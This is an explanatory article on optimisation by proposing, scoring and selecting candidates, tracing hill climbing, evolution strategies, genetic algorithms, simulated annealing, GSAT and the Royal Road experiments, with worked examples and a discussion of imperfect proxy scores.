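# Optimisation by proposing, scoring and selecting, and how it fails when the score is imperfect

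## How optimisation by proposing, scoring and selecting works

Optimisation is the search for the best solution to a problem by some measure of quality. In one large family of methods, a procedure proposes a possible solution, called a candidate, an evaluator scores it, and a rule decides whether to keep it. A candidate can be a string of bits, a circuit, a program, a text or the set of numbers inside a neural network. Hill climbing, for example, makes small changes to a single solution and keeps each change that does not lower the score. Evolutionary algorithms maintain a population of candidates and use the high scorers to produce the next generation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

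People mostly use these methods when they can judge a solution but do not know how to construct a good one. Sometimes scoring candidates is the only way to learn anything about the problem, as Lehre and Oliveto (2017) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*.

### The loop and its open choices

The methods share a loop of four steps:

1. Propose one or more new candidates, usually by altering candidates already in hand.
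2. Score each new candidate with the evaluator.
3. Select which candidates to keep.
4. Repeat from the first step, until the budget runs out or the result is good enough.

A 2026 lecture at the University of Virginia teaches nearly the same loop, with a language model as the source of the proposals.

The steps leave many choices open, including how much each proposal changes. A search over strings of n bits can flip exactly one bit per proposal, or it can flip each bit independently with probability 1/n, which Lehre and Oliveto give as the usual setting. The second method also flips one bit on average, but the number varies. For long strings, about 37% of proposals are identical to their parent, about 37% differ from it in one bit, and about 18% differ in two.

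Methods also differ in how many candidates they make and keep. The general scheme in the same work, the (μ+λ) evolutionary algorithm, starts each round with μ candidates and makes λ altered copies of randomly picked ones. It then keeps the μ highest-scoring candidates from the originals and copies combined. When μ and λ are both 1, this is a kind of hill climbing. Best-of-n sampling makes n proposals, keeps the best one and stops after one round. Scoring more candidates for each one kept raises the selection pressure, which is how strongly the method favours high scores.

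Methods also differ in how they treat worse candidates. Plain hill climbing rejects them. Late acceptance hill climbing compares a new candidate's score with the score from some number of steps earlier, so it can accept a candidate slightly worse than the current one. Tabu search moves to a worse neighbour when no better one is available, and forbids returning to places it has already visited. Each method also needs a rule for ties, which can matter a lot, as the example below shows.

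Users usually can't tell whether the search has reached the optimum, so they set a limit in advance. They set it as a number of evaluations, because scoring a candidate generally takes far longer than producing one. According to *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022), a thesis on methods that use only scores, one evaluation can take minutes or even days. When the task is to tune the settings of a machine-learning system, every evaluation means training a model.

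### Eight bits, five of them wrong

Suppose the target is a particular string of eight bits, and the search starts from a string with five wrong bits. The evaluator returns the number of correct bits, so the starting score is 3. Each trial flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string unless its score is lower.

With k bits wrong, the flip lands on a wrong bit with probability k/8. The score then rises by one and the search keeps the change. Any other flip spoils a right bit, the score falls, and the search stays with the string it had. So k never increases. An event with probability p takes 1/p trials on average, which makes the average wait at each stage 8/k:

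| Bits still wrong | Chance that a trial helps | Average trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 8 |

The total is 8(1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 18 trials, and the last bit alone accounts for 8 of them. The same arithmetic applies to collecting a full set of coupons, a comparison that *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) works out in detail. The last missing coupon takes the longest to find because most purchases bring a coupon the collector already has.

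Guessing whole strings at random, by comparison, takes 256 guesses on average, because each guess has one chance in 256 of being right. (A guesser who kept a list and never repeated a string would still need about 128.) The gap widens quickly as the string gets longer. Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, calculated that one-bit flips from a random starting string of n bits take an average number of trials very close to nH − 1/2, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(n/2). For 100 bits that is about 449 trials, while random guessing would take 2 to the power 100, or roughly 10 to the power 30.

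The search is faster than guessing because the evaluator scores partial success and the selection rule keeps it. A string with six right bits gets a higher score than one with five, and those six bits stay in place while the search works on the other two. The guesser has to get all eight right in one attempt.

Both halves of that explanation are necessary. Suppose the evaluator returns 1 for the complete target and 0 for everything else. In this needle-in-a-haystack problem, as Lehre and Oliveto explain, sampling other strings gives no information about where the target is. Every flip produces a tie until the target turns up, and since the rule keeps ties, the string wanders at random. If $h_k$ is the average number of trials needed to get from k wrong bits to k − 1, then $h_k = 8/k + ((8-k)/k)\,h_{k+1}$, with $h_8 = 1$. Adding up $h_5$ to $h_1$ gives about 308 trials, which is worse than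 guessing. Most of those trials are needed to correct the last bit, because with one bit wrong, seven of the eight possible flips lead away from the target and the rule accepts them as ties. If the rule rejected ties, the search would never leave its starting string.

If the informative score is restored but the search accepts every flip, good or bad, the string makes the same random walk, with the same average of 308.

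Some scores fall in between, such as a standard test problem that counts right bits only up to the first wrong one. A string with a wrong first bit scores 0 whatever follows, and the only single flip that can raise a string's score is that of its first wrong bit. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2018) gives the average number of trials needed to get all n bits right, using one-bit flips from a random start, as half of n squared. For eight bits that is 32 trials, against about 16 from a random start when every right bit counts.

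A population would apparently not have done better on the original problem, at least for algorithms that flip each bit independently at a fixed rate. Doerr gives a short proof of Witt's earlier result that these algorithms, whatever population they keep and whatever score they use, find a unique optimum no faster than the single-candidate version finds it when the score counts right bits. The comparison gives the single-candidate version the best of several random starts. Counting right bits is about as easy as a search problem gets, so the reasons for keeping many candidates have to come from harder problems.

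### Landscapes, local optima and plateaus

Easy and hard problems are usually pictured as landscapes. Each candidate is a place, candidates that differ by one small change are neighbours, and the score is the height. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced this picture in the early 1930s to describe evolution. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, recounts that Wright's mentor feared biologists would not follow the mathematics without drawings. Wright wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", though higher peaks may lie beyond the valleys around it.

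Such a peak is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, though better solutions exist elsewhere. A plateau is a region where neighbours all have the same score, so the score doesn't indicate which way to move. When the score is the number of correct bits, the eight-bit landscape is a single hill with the target on top. The needle problem is the opposite case, where the whole space is flat apart from one point. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) treats it as the simplest problem with a plateau, though not the easiest.

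A small change to the example creates a local optimum. Suppose the score still counts right bits, except that any string with exactly seven right scores 0. The search climbs from three right bits to six through one-bit flips, then stops permanently because all eight neighbours score lower. Six of them have five right bits and score 5, and the other two have seven and score 0.

The search can escape by making larger changes. If a trial flips a random pair of bits, it has a 1 in 28 chance of picking the right pair. Flipping only pairs would not have been enough, because each flip changes the number of right bits by two or not at all, so the search could never get from three right bits to eight. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) describes searches that mix one-bit and two-bit flips for problems where single flips lead to obvious local optima. If each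 trial is equally likely to flip one bit or two, the escape takes 56 trials on average. Flipping each bit with probability 1/8 also works, but takes about 143 trials on average, because most proposals flip the wrong number of bits or the wrong ones. A search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate can also escape through the strings that score 0.

Whether a string is a local optimum depends on the changes the search can make as well as on the score. A search that allows changes of every size can reach any string from any other and will eventually find the optimum, but this may take a very long time. If all eight bits have to flip at once, the chance per trial is one in 8 to the power 8, or about one in 16.8 million, compared with one in 256 for a blind guess. Lehre and Oliveto cite an artificial trap function on which the expected time grows like n to the power n.

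The landscape picture also has a weakness: people draw it with two horizontal dimensions. Wright himself estimated that a faithful version for a species would need about 9,000. Pigliucci warns that intuitions from low-dimensional drawings are unreliable for landscapes with many dimensions, and cites work by Sergey Gavrilets in the 1990s suggesting that the problem of crossing from peak to peak may disappear altogether in such landscapes. The rough reason is that a string of n bits has n one-bit neighbours, each of which is a possible way out. How often real problems have true dead ends has to be checked case by case.

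### What a gradient adds

When a candidate is a list of continuous numbers and the score varies smoothly with each of them, calculus can be used to find the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each number changes. Gradient descent uses it to change all the numbers at once, in the direction that lowers the error fastest. This requires a differentiable score and, in practice, a formula or computer code from which to calculate the gradient. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the whole gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as computing the score, and always less than six times, though it needs extra memory. That ratio does not grow with the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. By contrast, estimating the gradient by changing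 one number at a time would take a million extra evaluations of the score for a million parameters. The propose-score-select loop needs only the score itself, so it also works on the eight-bit string, where a bit cannot be partly flipped, and on laboratory experiments or simulations that nobody can differentiate. However, *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) says that giving up derivatives typically limits accuracy, expense or problem size, and *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* recommends against it whenever derivatives can be obtained with reasonable effort.

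### The score and the goal

The eight-bit example is artificial because its evaluator contains the answer, so a higher score always means a string closer to the target. Designers of real evaluators seldom have the answer, and often they cannot measure what they want.

A school, for example, wants its pupils to be well educated, which is the intended objective. It measures their scores on a standardised test, which is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in. As *against proxy* acknowledges, a proxy lets people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. But a test has a limited number of questions, and some of the intended results of education appear only years later. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives finite resources and missing information about the long term as general reasons why a proxy is unlikely to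 match its goal perfectly.

Now suppose the school runs the loop on its lesson plans. Each term it changes one plan, tests the pupils, and keeps the change if the average score has not fallen. One change teaches the pupils to read better. Another drills them in the format of the questions, which *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) describes as teaching to the test. Each raises the average by three points. The selection rule treats both changes the same because it compares only test scores. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Trying more lesson plans, or running the loop for more terms, gives the school more chances to find a plan with a high test score, but no more information about which plans educate the pupils.

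## The first methods, from the 1950s to the 1970s

The first people to propose the loop wanted a machine or a factory to improve without anyone working out the improvements in advance. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

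He hoped this would be faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter can judge a machine without waiting to see whether it survives. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Most of the methods built over the next 25 years lacked this second advantage, because they made changes without first looking for the cause of a weakness.

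Turing did see a use for chance, though. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). Counting up from 51 never repeats a number, but may have to go through a long stretch with no solutions. Drawing numbers at random may repeat some, but needs no record of what has been tried. Turing thought the random method better for a learning machine, because many different behaviours would presumably satisfy a teacher.

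### Evolution in a chemical plant

The British statistician George Box brought the loop to industry. In his 1957 paper *Evolutionary Operation*, he argued that a factory should produce both its product and information about how to improve it. The candidate here is a group of settings, such as a temperature and a concentration, and the evaluator is the full-scale plant.

The plant must keep making goods it can sell, so the changes must be small. With two settings, the staff run the process at its current values and at the four combinations of slightly higher and slightly lower values. They repeatedly cycle through these five points, keeping a running average of the results at each. When one direction is clearly better, they move the centre of the pattern that way and start again.

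The repetition is necessary because two runs at identical settings give different results. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, then after n rounds the estimated effect of one setting has a standard error of s divided by the square root of n. If the true effect is half of s, it takes 16 rounds, or 80 runs, before the effect is twice its standard error. A plant manager who compared single runs would often keep a change for the worse, unlike in the eight-bit example, where a comparison of two scores was always right.

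### Friedberg's program-writing machine

Box's staff chose the changes and read the results themselves. Richard Friedberg wanted a computer to do all of it, with computer programs as the candidates. He reasoned, as the Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958, that a machine could translate languages or practise a profession only if people understood those activities precisely enough to program them, or if the machine could manage without precise instructions.

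Friedberg ran the experiment in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704, which simulated three parts: a very simple computer named Herman, a Teacher that judged Herman's output, and a Learner that altered Herman's program. Each program had 64 instructions. A typical task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned place. The Learner started from a random program, ran it, and recorded whether it succeeded. It kept a record for each location in the program and chose for that location the instruction "most often associated with a successful result" (*A Learning Machine*, 1958). So it selected whole programs only indirectly, by selecting single instructions.

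Friedberg reported limited success. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would. Pure chance here means writing 64 random instructions, testing the program, and starting again if it fails.

Selection can be much worse than no selection because changing one instruction in a program that fails usually gives a program that fails in the same way. If only one change in 1,000 affected what the program did, 1,000 trials would give about as much information as one, whereas each fresh random program is a new attempt. Selection also did worse than guessing in the needle-in-a-haystack search, though by less, taking 308 trials against 256.

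In *A Learning Machine*, the second part of the work, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the program generator and the scoring, and tried starting the machine with some useful instructions. These changes improved its performance to only a little worse than chance. They compared runs with and without the scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky disagreed, and thought each improvement had merely made the search take larger steps, which made it more random and so brought its results closer to chance.

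The two claims concern different comparisons, so both could be accurate. But pure chance requires no design, so Minsky was surely right to ask for at least one result better than chance before calling the mechanism a basis for learning.

In the second study, Friedberg and colleagues did succeed with another method, which was to split problems into parts and solve the parts in order of difficulty. If each of two parts takes 100,000 random trials, solving them separately takes 200,000 trials, while getting both right in the same trial takes 10 billion. Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement.

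### Minsky's diagnosis

Minsky valued hill climbing where it applied. The method nudges each of many numerical inputs to find which direction is uphill, then moves that way. The effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, which he saw as its great advantage. He also described a version in which all the inputs jitter at once and a separate unit for each input correlates that input's jitter with the output.

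He argued that even a perfect way of comparing candidates would leave the search no faster than trying everything, unless the search also had a way of picking new candidates that resemble the good ones in a respect that matters. He called this a "heuristic connection". In the eight-bit example, the connection is the one-bit flip, which works because strings one flip apart have nearly equal scores.

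Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the search more often fails to find any significant peak than gets stuck on a false peak, or local optimum, which many people at the time took to be the main obstacle. He had noticed that a small change in a parameter usually either leaves performance unchanged or changes it a lot. The landscape then consists mostly of plateaus, and he named this the mesa phenomenon. Small steps on a plateau provide no information, and steps large enough to leave it essentially rule out hill climbing. The remaining hope is a different heuristic connection, meaning a different rule for which candidates count as neighbours.

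This problem is severe for programs, and a score that gives partial credit does not necessarily remove it. Suppose the Teacher had counted how many of the four possible inputs to AND gave the right output. A program that always answers 0 would score three out of four, but it might contain no instruction that a correct AND program could use.

The other half of the diagnosis was what Minsky called the credit-assignment problem. A program's instructions work in groups, so how often one instruction appeared in successful runs is a poor measure of its value. Games have the same problem. Minsky quoted Allen Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for a machine to learn in any reasonable time. Each result provides at most 1.6 bits of information to divide among all the decisions in the game.

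Arthur Samuel's checkers program avoided this by scoring every move. It compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights in its scoring formula. Minsky called it the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

Minsky also considered a machine that learns which signals tend to come before the Teacher's rewards, and then rewards itself for producing them. This would give it partial credit along the way and might eventually let it do without the Teacher. But he warned that the values of such a system "may drift to a non-adaptive condition". The learned signals are a proxy objective, like the test in the school example.

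### The evolution strategy

In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then students at the Technical University of Berlin, used the loop to reduce the drag on a plate in a wind tunnel. The plate was made of six strips joined by five hinges, and each hinge had 51 positions, which gives about 345 million shapes. They made small random changes to the hinges, measured the drag and kept the better shape. They already knew that the flat plate had the least drag, so the experiment tested the method. The search started from a folded plate and did flatten it.

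Schwefel then tried a harder case, a nozzle for hot water that flashes into steam. He built it from interchangeable rings so that he could change its profile piece by piece. In 1970, he and Jürgen Klockgether reported that selection had raised the nozzle's efficiency from about 55% to nearly 80% and produced an odd, bulging profile that no engineer had drawn.

The simplest form of their method, the (1+1) evolution strategy, has one parent and one offspring. The candidate is a list of n numbers, x. Each trial does the following:

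1. Draw n random numbers z from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Form the offspring x + σz, where σ is the step size.
3. Measure the offspring, and let it replace the parent if it is at least as good.

Take two numbers, with x² + y² as the error to reduce, and start at (4, 3) with σ = 1. Five trials might go like this:

| Random draw | Offspring | Error | Parent afterwards |
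|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.8) | (4.5, 2.2) | 25.09 | (4, 3), error 25 |
| (−1.2, 0.3) | (2.8, 3.3) | 18.73 | (2.8, 3.3) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | (3.7, 3.7) | 27.38 | (2.8, 3.3) |
| (−0.6, −1.1) | (2.2, 2.2) | 9.68 | (2.2, 2.2) |
| (1.3, −0.2) | (3.5, 2.0) | 16.25 | (2.2, 2.2) |

A step size of 1 works well here. But once the parent reaches (0.3, 0.2), only about one offspring in 17 lands closer to the target, because most steps overshoot. The step size has to shrink as the search gets closer, but the distance to the target is unknown.

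In his 1973 book *Evolutionsstrategie*, Rechenberg proposed adjusting σ according to how often offspring beat their parent. If more than one in five do, the steps are too small and σ should grow; if fewer do, σ should shrink. Schwefel's version counts the successes over the last 10n trials, then divides σ by 0.85 to increase it or multiplies it by 0.85 to reduce it. With n = 2, that means 20 trials and a target of four successes. The table's rate of two successes in five would give eight in 20, so σ would rise from 1 to about 1.18.

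The fraction comes from two idealised landscapes with many dimensions. In the first, the error depends only on the distance R to the target. A random step has a part that points along the line to the target, of length σg, where g is a single normal draw. The rest of the step goes sideways, and its squared length is close to nσ². The new squared distance is therefore about R² − 2Rσg + nσ², and the offspring is better only if g is greater than nσ/2R. Small steps succeed almost half the time but gain little, while large steps gain more when they succeed and seldom do. Averaging over g gives the trade-off:

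| Step size σ, as a multiple of R/n | Chance of success | Average gain per trial, as a multiple of R/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 27% | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 3.0 | 7% | 0.09 |

At the best step size, 27% of trials succeed, and halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.4n trials, where n is the number of parameters. This linear growth is the advantage Minsky had seen in hill climbing.

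The second landscape is a narrow corridor that slopes upwards, and any step that lands outside its walls fails. Half of all steps go forwards, and the chance of staying inside the walls falls as $e^{-c\sigma}$, where c depends on the width and the number of dimensions. Progress is then proportional to $\sigma e^{-c\sigma}$, which is largest when the chance of staying inside is 1/e. Progress is therefore fastest at a success rate of 1/(2e), or about 18%. A success rate of one fifth lies between the results for the two landscapes, and on the first landscape it makes progress only about 7% slower than the maximum.

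The rule assumes that smaller steps succeed more often, which is not always true. At a sharp ridge in two dimensions, the directions that lead to improvement may span less than 72 degrees, a fifth of the circle. Fewer than one in five steps then succeed, however small the steps become, so σ keeps shrinking and the search can stall far from the optimum. On one of Minsky's mesas, no offspring is strictly better than its parent. If ties do not count as successes, the rule shrinks the steps there, although the search needs larger ones.

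Schwefel went on to develop versions with several parents and many offspring, and later work interpreted some evolution strategies as estimates of a gradient.

### Holland's genetic algorithm

John Holland at the University of Michigan started from a different part of biology. In the evolution strategy all novelty comes from mutation. Holland, in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975), put the weight on recombining candidates that already exist. His genetic algorithm keeps a population of bit strings and produces each new generation in four steps:

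1. Score every string.
2. Draw parents at random, each with a probability proportional to its score.
3. Cross over some pairs: pick a random cut point and swap everything after it.
4. Mutate the results by flipping each bit with a small probability.

Suppose the target is a string of eight ones, the score is the number of ones, and the population is 11100000, 00000111, 10000000 and 00001000. The scores are 3, 3, 1 and 1, with an average of 2. In four draws with probability proportional to score, each of the first two strings is picked 1.5 times on average, and each of the others 0.5 times. If the first two cross after the third bit, they produce 11100111, which scores 6, and 00000000, which scores 0. Getting from 3 to 6 by flipping one bit at a time would have taken at least three successful trials.

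When selection is in proportion to score, adding 100 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but removes almost all the selection pressure. The best strings are then each picked 103/102 times on average, or about 1.01.

Holland analysed the algorithm by following patterns instead of whole strings. A schema H is a template such as 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, in which a star matches either bit. Its order o(H) is the number of fixed bits, here 2. Its defining length δ(H) is the distance between the outermost fixed bits, here 1. Write m(H,t) for the number of strings in generation t that match H, f(H,t) for their average score and f̄(t) for the average of the whole population. With strings of length ℓ, crossover probability $p_c$ and mutation probability $p_m$, the schema theorem states:

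$$E[m(H,t+1)] \ \ge\ m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H,t)}{\bar f(t)}\left[1-p_c\,\frac{\delta(H)}{\ell-1}\right](1-p_m)^{o(H)}$$

The left side is the expected number of matching strings in the next generation. The ratio of averages on the right comes from selection. The term in square brackets accounts for crossover, which can break the pattern only if the cut falls between its outermost fixed bits. The last factor is the chance that mutation changes none of the fixed bits.

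If $p_c$ = 0.7, $p_m$ = 0.01 and the schema 11\*\*\*\*\*\* scores 25% above average, the theorem guarantees expected growth by a factor of at least 1.25 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 1.10. For 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, with the same advantage, the crossover factor is 0.3 and the bound falls to 0.37, so growth is not guaranteed. Short, low-order patterns with above-average scores therefore tend to spread. Holland and his followers regarded them as building blocks that crossover assembles into good solutions. They also stressed that each eight-bit string matches 256 schemata, so scoring one string gives some evidence about all of them.

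The theorem is correct, but it covers only one generation. Its advocates often described good schemata as multiplying exponentially, which requires their advantage over the population average to last. Ten copies growing by 10% a generation would number more than 100 after 25 generations, which is impossible in a population of 100. As a schema spreads, the population's average rises towards the schema's own, and the advantage disappears.

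John Grefenstette, Michael Vose and others raised such objections around 1990. One difficulty is that f(H,t) averages only the strings present in the population, so it may be a poor guide to the schema's real worth. In the population of four above, both fixed bits of the schema \*\*\*00\*\*\* are wrong, yet selection favours it because the three strings that match it average 2.33, against 2 for the population. The schema \*\*\*\*1\*\*\* has its one fixed bit right, but only the string 00001000 matches it, and selection is expected to halve its share. The wrong bits spread because they are in the same strings as good ones, which is another case of Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

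The inequality also does not show that crossover helps, a question that researchers later tested by experiment. Crossover appears in the formula only as a source of damage to patterns, and the bound is highest when $p_c$ is zero. The theorem also holds for any positive score, including one that assigns each string a number at random, which gives no reason to expect good patterns to combine into better strings. It therefore cannot explain why a genetic algorithm finds excellent solutions to one problem and fails on another.

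## Which problems these methods solve: results of the 1980s and 1990s

Holland's schema theorem gave no way to predict which problems a genetic algorithm would solve. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers learned more by running simple searches on combinatorial problems, in which a solution is an arrangement of separate items. The best known is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities.

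In the travelling salesman problem, scoring a tour takes only one addition per city, but 20 cities allow about 60 million billion tours. Every exact method known in 1983 needed computing time that grew exponentially with the number of cities. The largest problem that Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) knew to have a published, proven solution had 318 cities. Their paper, *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, reported good tours for up to 6,000 cities, without proof that these were the best.

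### Exchange moves and restarts

A hill-climbing search needs a small change that turns one tour into another. Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan had introduced a family of such changes by the early 1970s, and the simplest reverses one section of the tour. Suppose four cities, A, B, C and D, are the corners, in order, of a square with sides of length 1. The tour A–C–B–D–A follows two sides and both diagonals, so its length is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Reversing the section C–B gives A–B–C–D–A, which follows the four sides and has length 4.

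A reversal replaces only two links of the tour, so the computer can work out the change in length from four distances, however many cities there are. With 400 cities there are 79,400 possible reversals, and a tour that none of them shortens is a local optimum. Specialists call such a tour 2-opt. Exchanging three links at a time leaves fewer local optima, but there are more than 10 million ways to choose three links from 400.

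The usual remedy for a dead end was to run the search again from new random starts and keep the best result. If each run has a 5% chance of reaching the optimum, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Restarts help much less when the chance per run is tiny, as it often is on large problems.

### Simulated annealing

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, who worked at an IBM research centre, compared the difficulty with the cooling of a molten solid. A melt that cools suddenly solidifies with many defects, while slow cooling, or annealing, lets the atoms settle into a nearly perfect crystal. Hill climbing resembles sudden cooling, since it never accepts a change for the worse. They borrowed a different rule from a 1953 method for simulating atoms at a fixed temperature:

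- If the new candidate is at least as good as the current one, accept it.
- If it is worse by an amount Δ, accept it with probability exp(−Δ/T).

T is the temperature, a number in the same units as the score. It starts high and falls in stages, which changes what the search will tolerate:

| Temperature T | Chance of accepting a loss of 1 | Chance of accepting a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% |
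| 2 | 61% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.005% |

Large losses become rare long before small ones do, so the search settles the large features of a solution first. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed this in a 400-city problem with the cities grouped in nine regions. At T = 1.2, the routes within each region were still disordered, but long trips across the gaps were already becoming rare. Below 0.8, the tours had the smallest possible number of long trips. Below 0.4, the long trips stopped changing, and only the routes within the regions kept improving.

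"Optimization by Simulated Annealing" also reports a test on an IBM microprocessor with about 5,000 logic gates, divided between two chips. A signal that crosses from one chip to the other needs a pin on each, so the score to be minimised was the total number of pins plus a penalty for dividing the gates unevenly. Each proposal moved one random gate to the other chip. A random division needed about 3,000 pins per chip. Several runs that accepted only improvements ended with about 700 pins per chip. Annealing started at temperature T = 10, multiplied the temperature by 0.9 at each stage, and ended with 353 pins on one chip and 321 on the other.

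When Kirkpatrick and colleagues stopped penalising imbalances of fewer than 100 gates, they found chips with 271 and 183 pins, a third fewer in total than with the first score. That score had favoured an exactly even division, which the design apparently did not need.

Since an annealing run takes longer than a hill-climbing run, it is fairer to compare it with several hill-climbing runs. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, 1984), a follow-up with the same main title as the original, made this comparison on the task of dividing random networks of 512 points in half while cutting as few links as possible. One annealing run took as long as 12 hill-climbing runs and beat their average by five to ten standard deviations, depending on the network. The best of 12 hill-climbing runs should beat the average by only about two standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve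 that far out, it would take about 3.5 million hill-climbing runs to beat the average by five.

Annealing's advantage over restarts grew with the size of the network. On networks of 2,048 points it was 10 to 18 standard deviations, though one annealing run took the same time as 14 to 24 restarts. Kirkpatrick attributed this to the many small flaws in different places in a large solution. Their total varies little from run to run, so nearly every restart ends at about the same mediocre score.

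The gains on tours were smaller. Over eight 400-city problems, annealing with two-link exchanges gave tours 7% shorter than hill climbing with the same exchanges. Its tours were also 2% shorter than those from an exhaustive search of three-link exchanges, and it took less time (420 seconds against 544). But on 100-city problems, annealing needed about 100 times as much computing as two-link hill climbing to shorten tours by about 5%. Kirkpatrick acknowledged that the simplest methods might be entirely adequate in practice.

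In 1989, Johnson, Aragon and colleagues gave annealing a harder test in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, comparing it with the best specialised method for dividing networks, which Kernighan and Lin had published in 1970. Annealing tended to do better on large random networks with few links, even after allowing for annealing's much longer running time. It did substantially worse on networks with a geometric structure. Johnson and colleagues called annealing's success "mixed" and doubted that the details of the physical analogy had much to do with performance.

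Annealing provably ends at an optimum with a probability that approaches 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. But Johnson and colleagues knew of only one paper that estimated the time required, and its estimate was exponential even for a very simple problem. In practice, people stop far earlier and choose the cooling schedule by trial and error. Johnson and colleagues noted that this makes the method hard to refute, because its defenders can always blame a bad result on the settings.

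### GSAT and logical formulas

The next surprising result concerned satisfiability, the problem in logic of finding true or false values for variables that make a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c", and every clause must be true. Making a and c true and b false satisfies all three.

The traditional programs worked by backtracking. They fixed the variables one at a time and went back whenever a clause became impossible to satisfy. In 1992 Bart Selman and colleagues introduced GSAT, which Gent and Walsh (1993) describe as a randomised hill-climbing procedure. It works as follows:

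1. Give every variable a random value.
2. Flip the variable whose change leaves the most clauses satisfied, even if the total doesn't rise.
3. Stop if every clause holds. Otherwise repeat step 2, up to a fixed number of flips (about ten times the number of variables is usually enough).
4. If the flips run out, start again from new random values.

The best backtracking programs could solve hard random formulas with up to 350 variables in about an hour on a workstation, but 450 variables were too many. *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* (Selman and Kautz, 1993) reported that GSAT, with some random steps added, solved formulas with 1,500 variables in under an hour. These results apply only to formulas that have a solution. Unlike backtracking, GSAT cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

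Selman and Kautz then found that, on a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, GSAT improved steadily for only about the first 5% of its flips. The rest moved it sideways across plateaus, where the best available flip left the number of satisfied clauses unchanged. These plateaus had exits, which GSAT found by continuing to move, although Minsky had expected plateaus to defeat hill climbing.

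This explained why some sensible refinements failed. Choosing better starting values saved little time, because it shortened only the first 5% of the search. Annealing did worse than GSAT on the same formula, with five clauses still unsatisfied after the number of flips GSAT had needed to solve it, which was fewer than 500. Annealing accepts bad changes early on, which helps it escape deep local minima, but here this mostly wasted time. Selman and Kautz found no cooling schedule that beat GSAT, though they could not rule out that one existed.

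The comparison with backtracking is now out of date. According to *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* (Prestwich and Lynce, 2007), local search improved considerably, often by giving clauses different weights, and backtracking programs improved a great deal by learning new clauses during the search.

### The Royal Road experiments

Annealing and GSAT both work on a single candidate. Holland's followers believed that a population would do better wherever crossover could combine good parts. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) proposed studying this on landscapes designed to contain the relevant features. Its simplest test problem, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. A string scores 8 points for each block of all ones and nothing for an incomplete block.

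The designers expected crossover to combine finished blocks from different strings, and hill climbing to struggle because all eight bits in a block must be right before the score rises. But Mitchell, Holland and Forrest reported in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* that the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations over 200 runs to find the best string. Random-mutation hill climbing, which flips one random bit and keeps the result unless the score falls, needed only 6,179.

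Accepting ties was probably essential. Two other forms of hill climbing, which look for a flip that raises the score, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. Only about 22% of random strings on R1 have such a flip.

The hill climber's time is easy to predict. Each block is a needle-in-a-haystack problem that takes 301 trials on average from a random start. The first of the eight blocks takes about that long, because every flip lands in an unfinished block. Later blocks take longer, because more flips hit finished blocks and the search rejects them. When only one block remains, one flip in eight lands in it, so that block takes 8 × 301 trials. The total is 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8), or about 6,550 trials, close to the experimental result.

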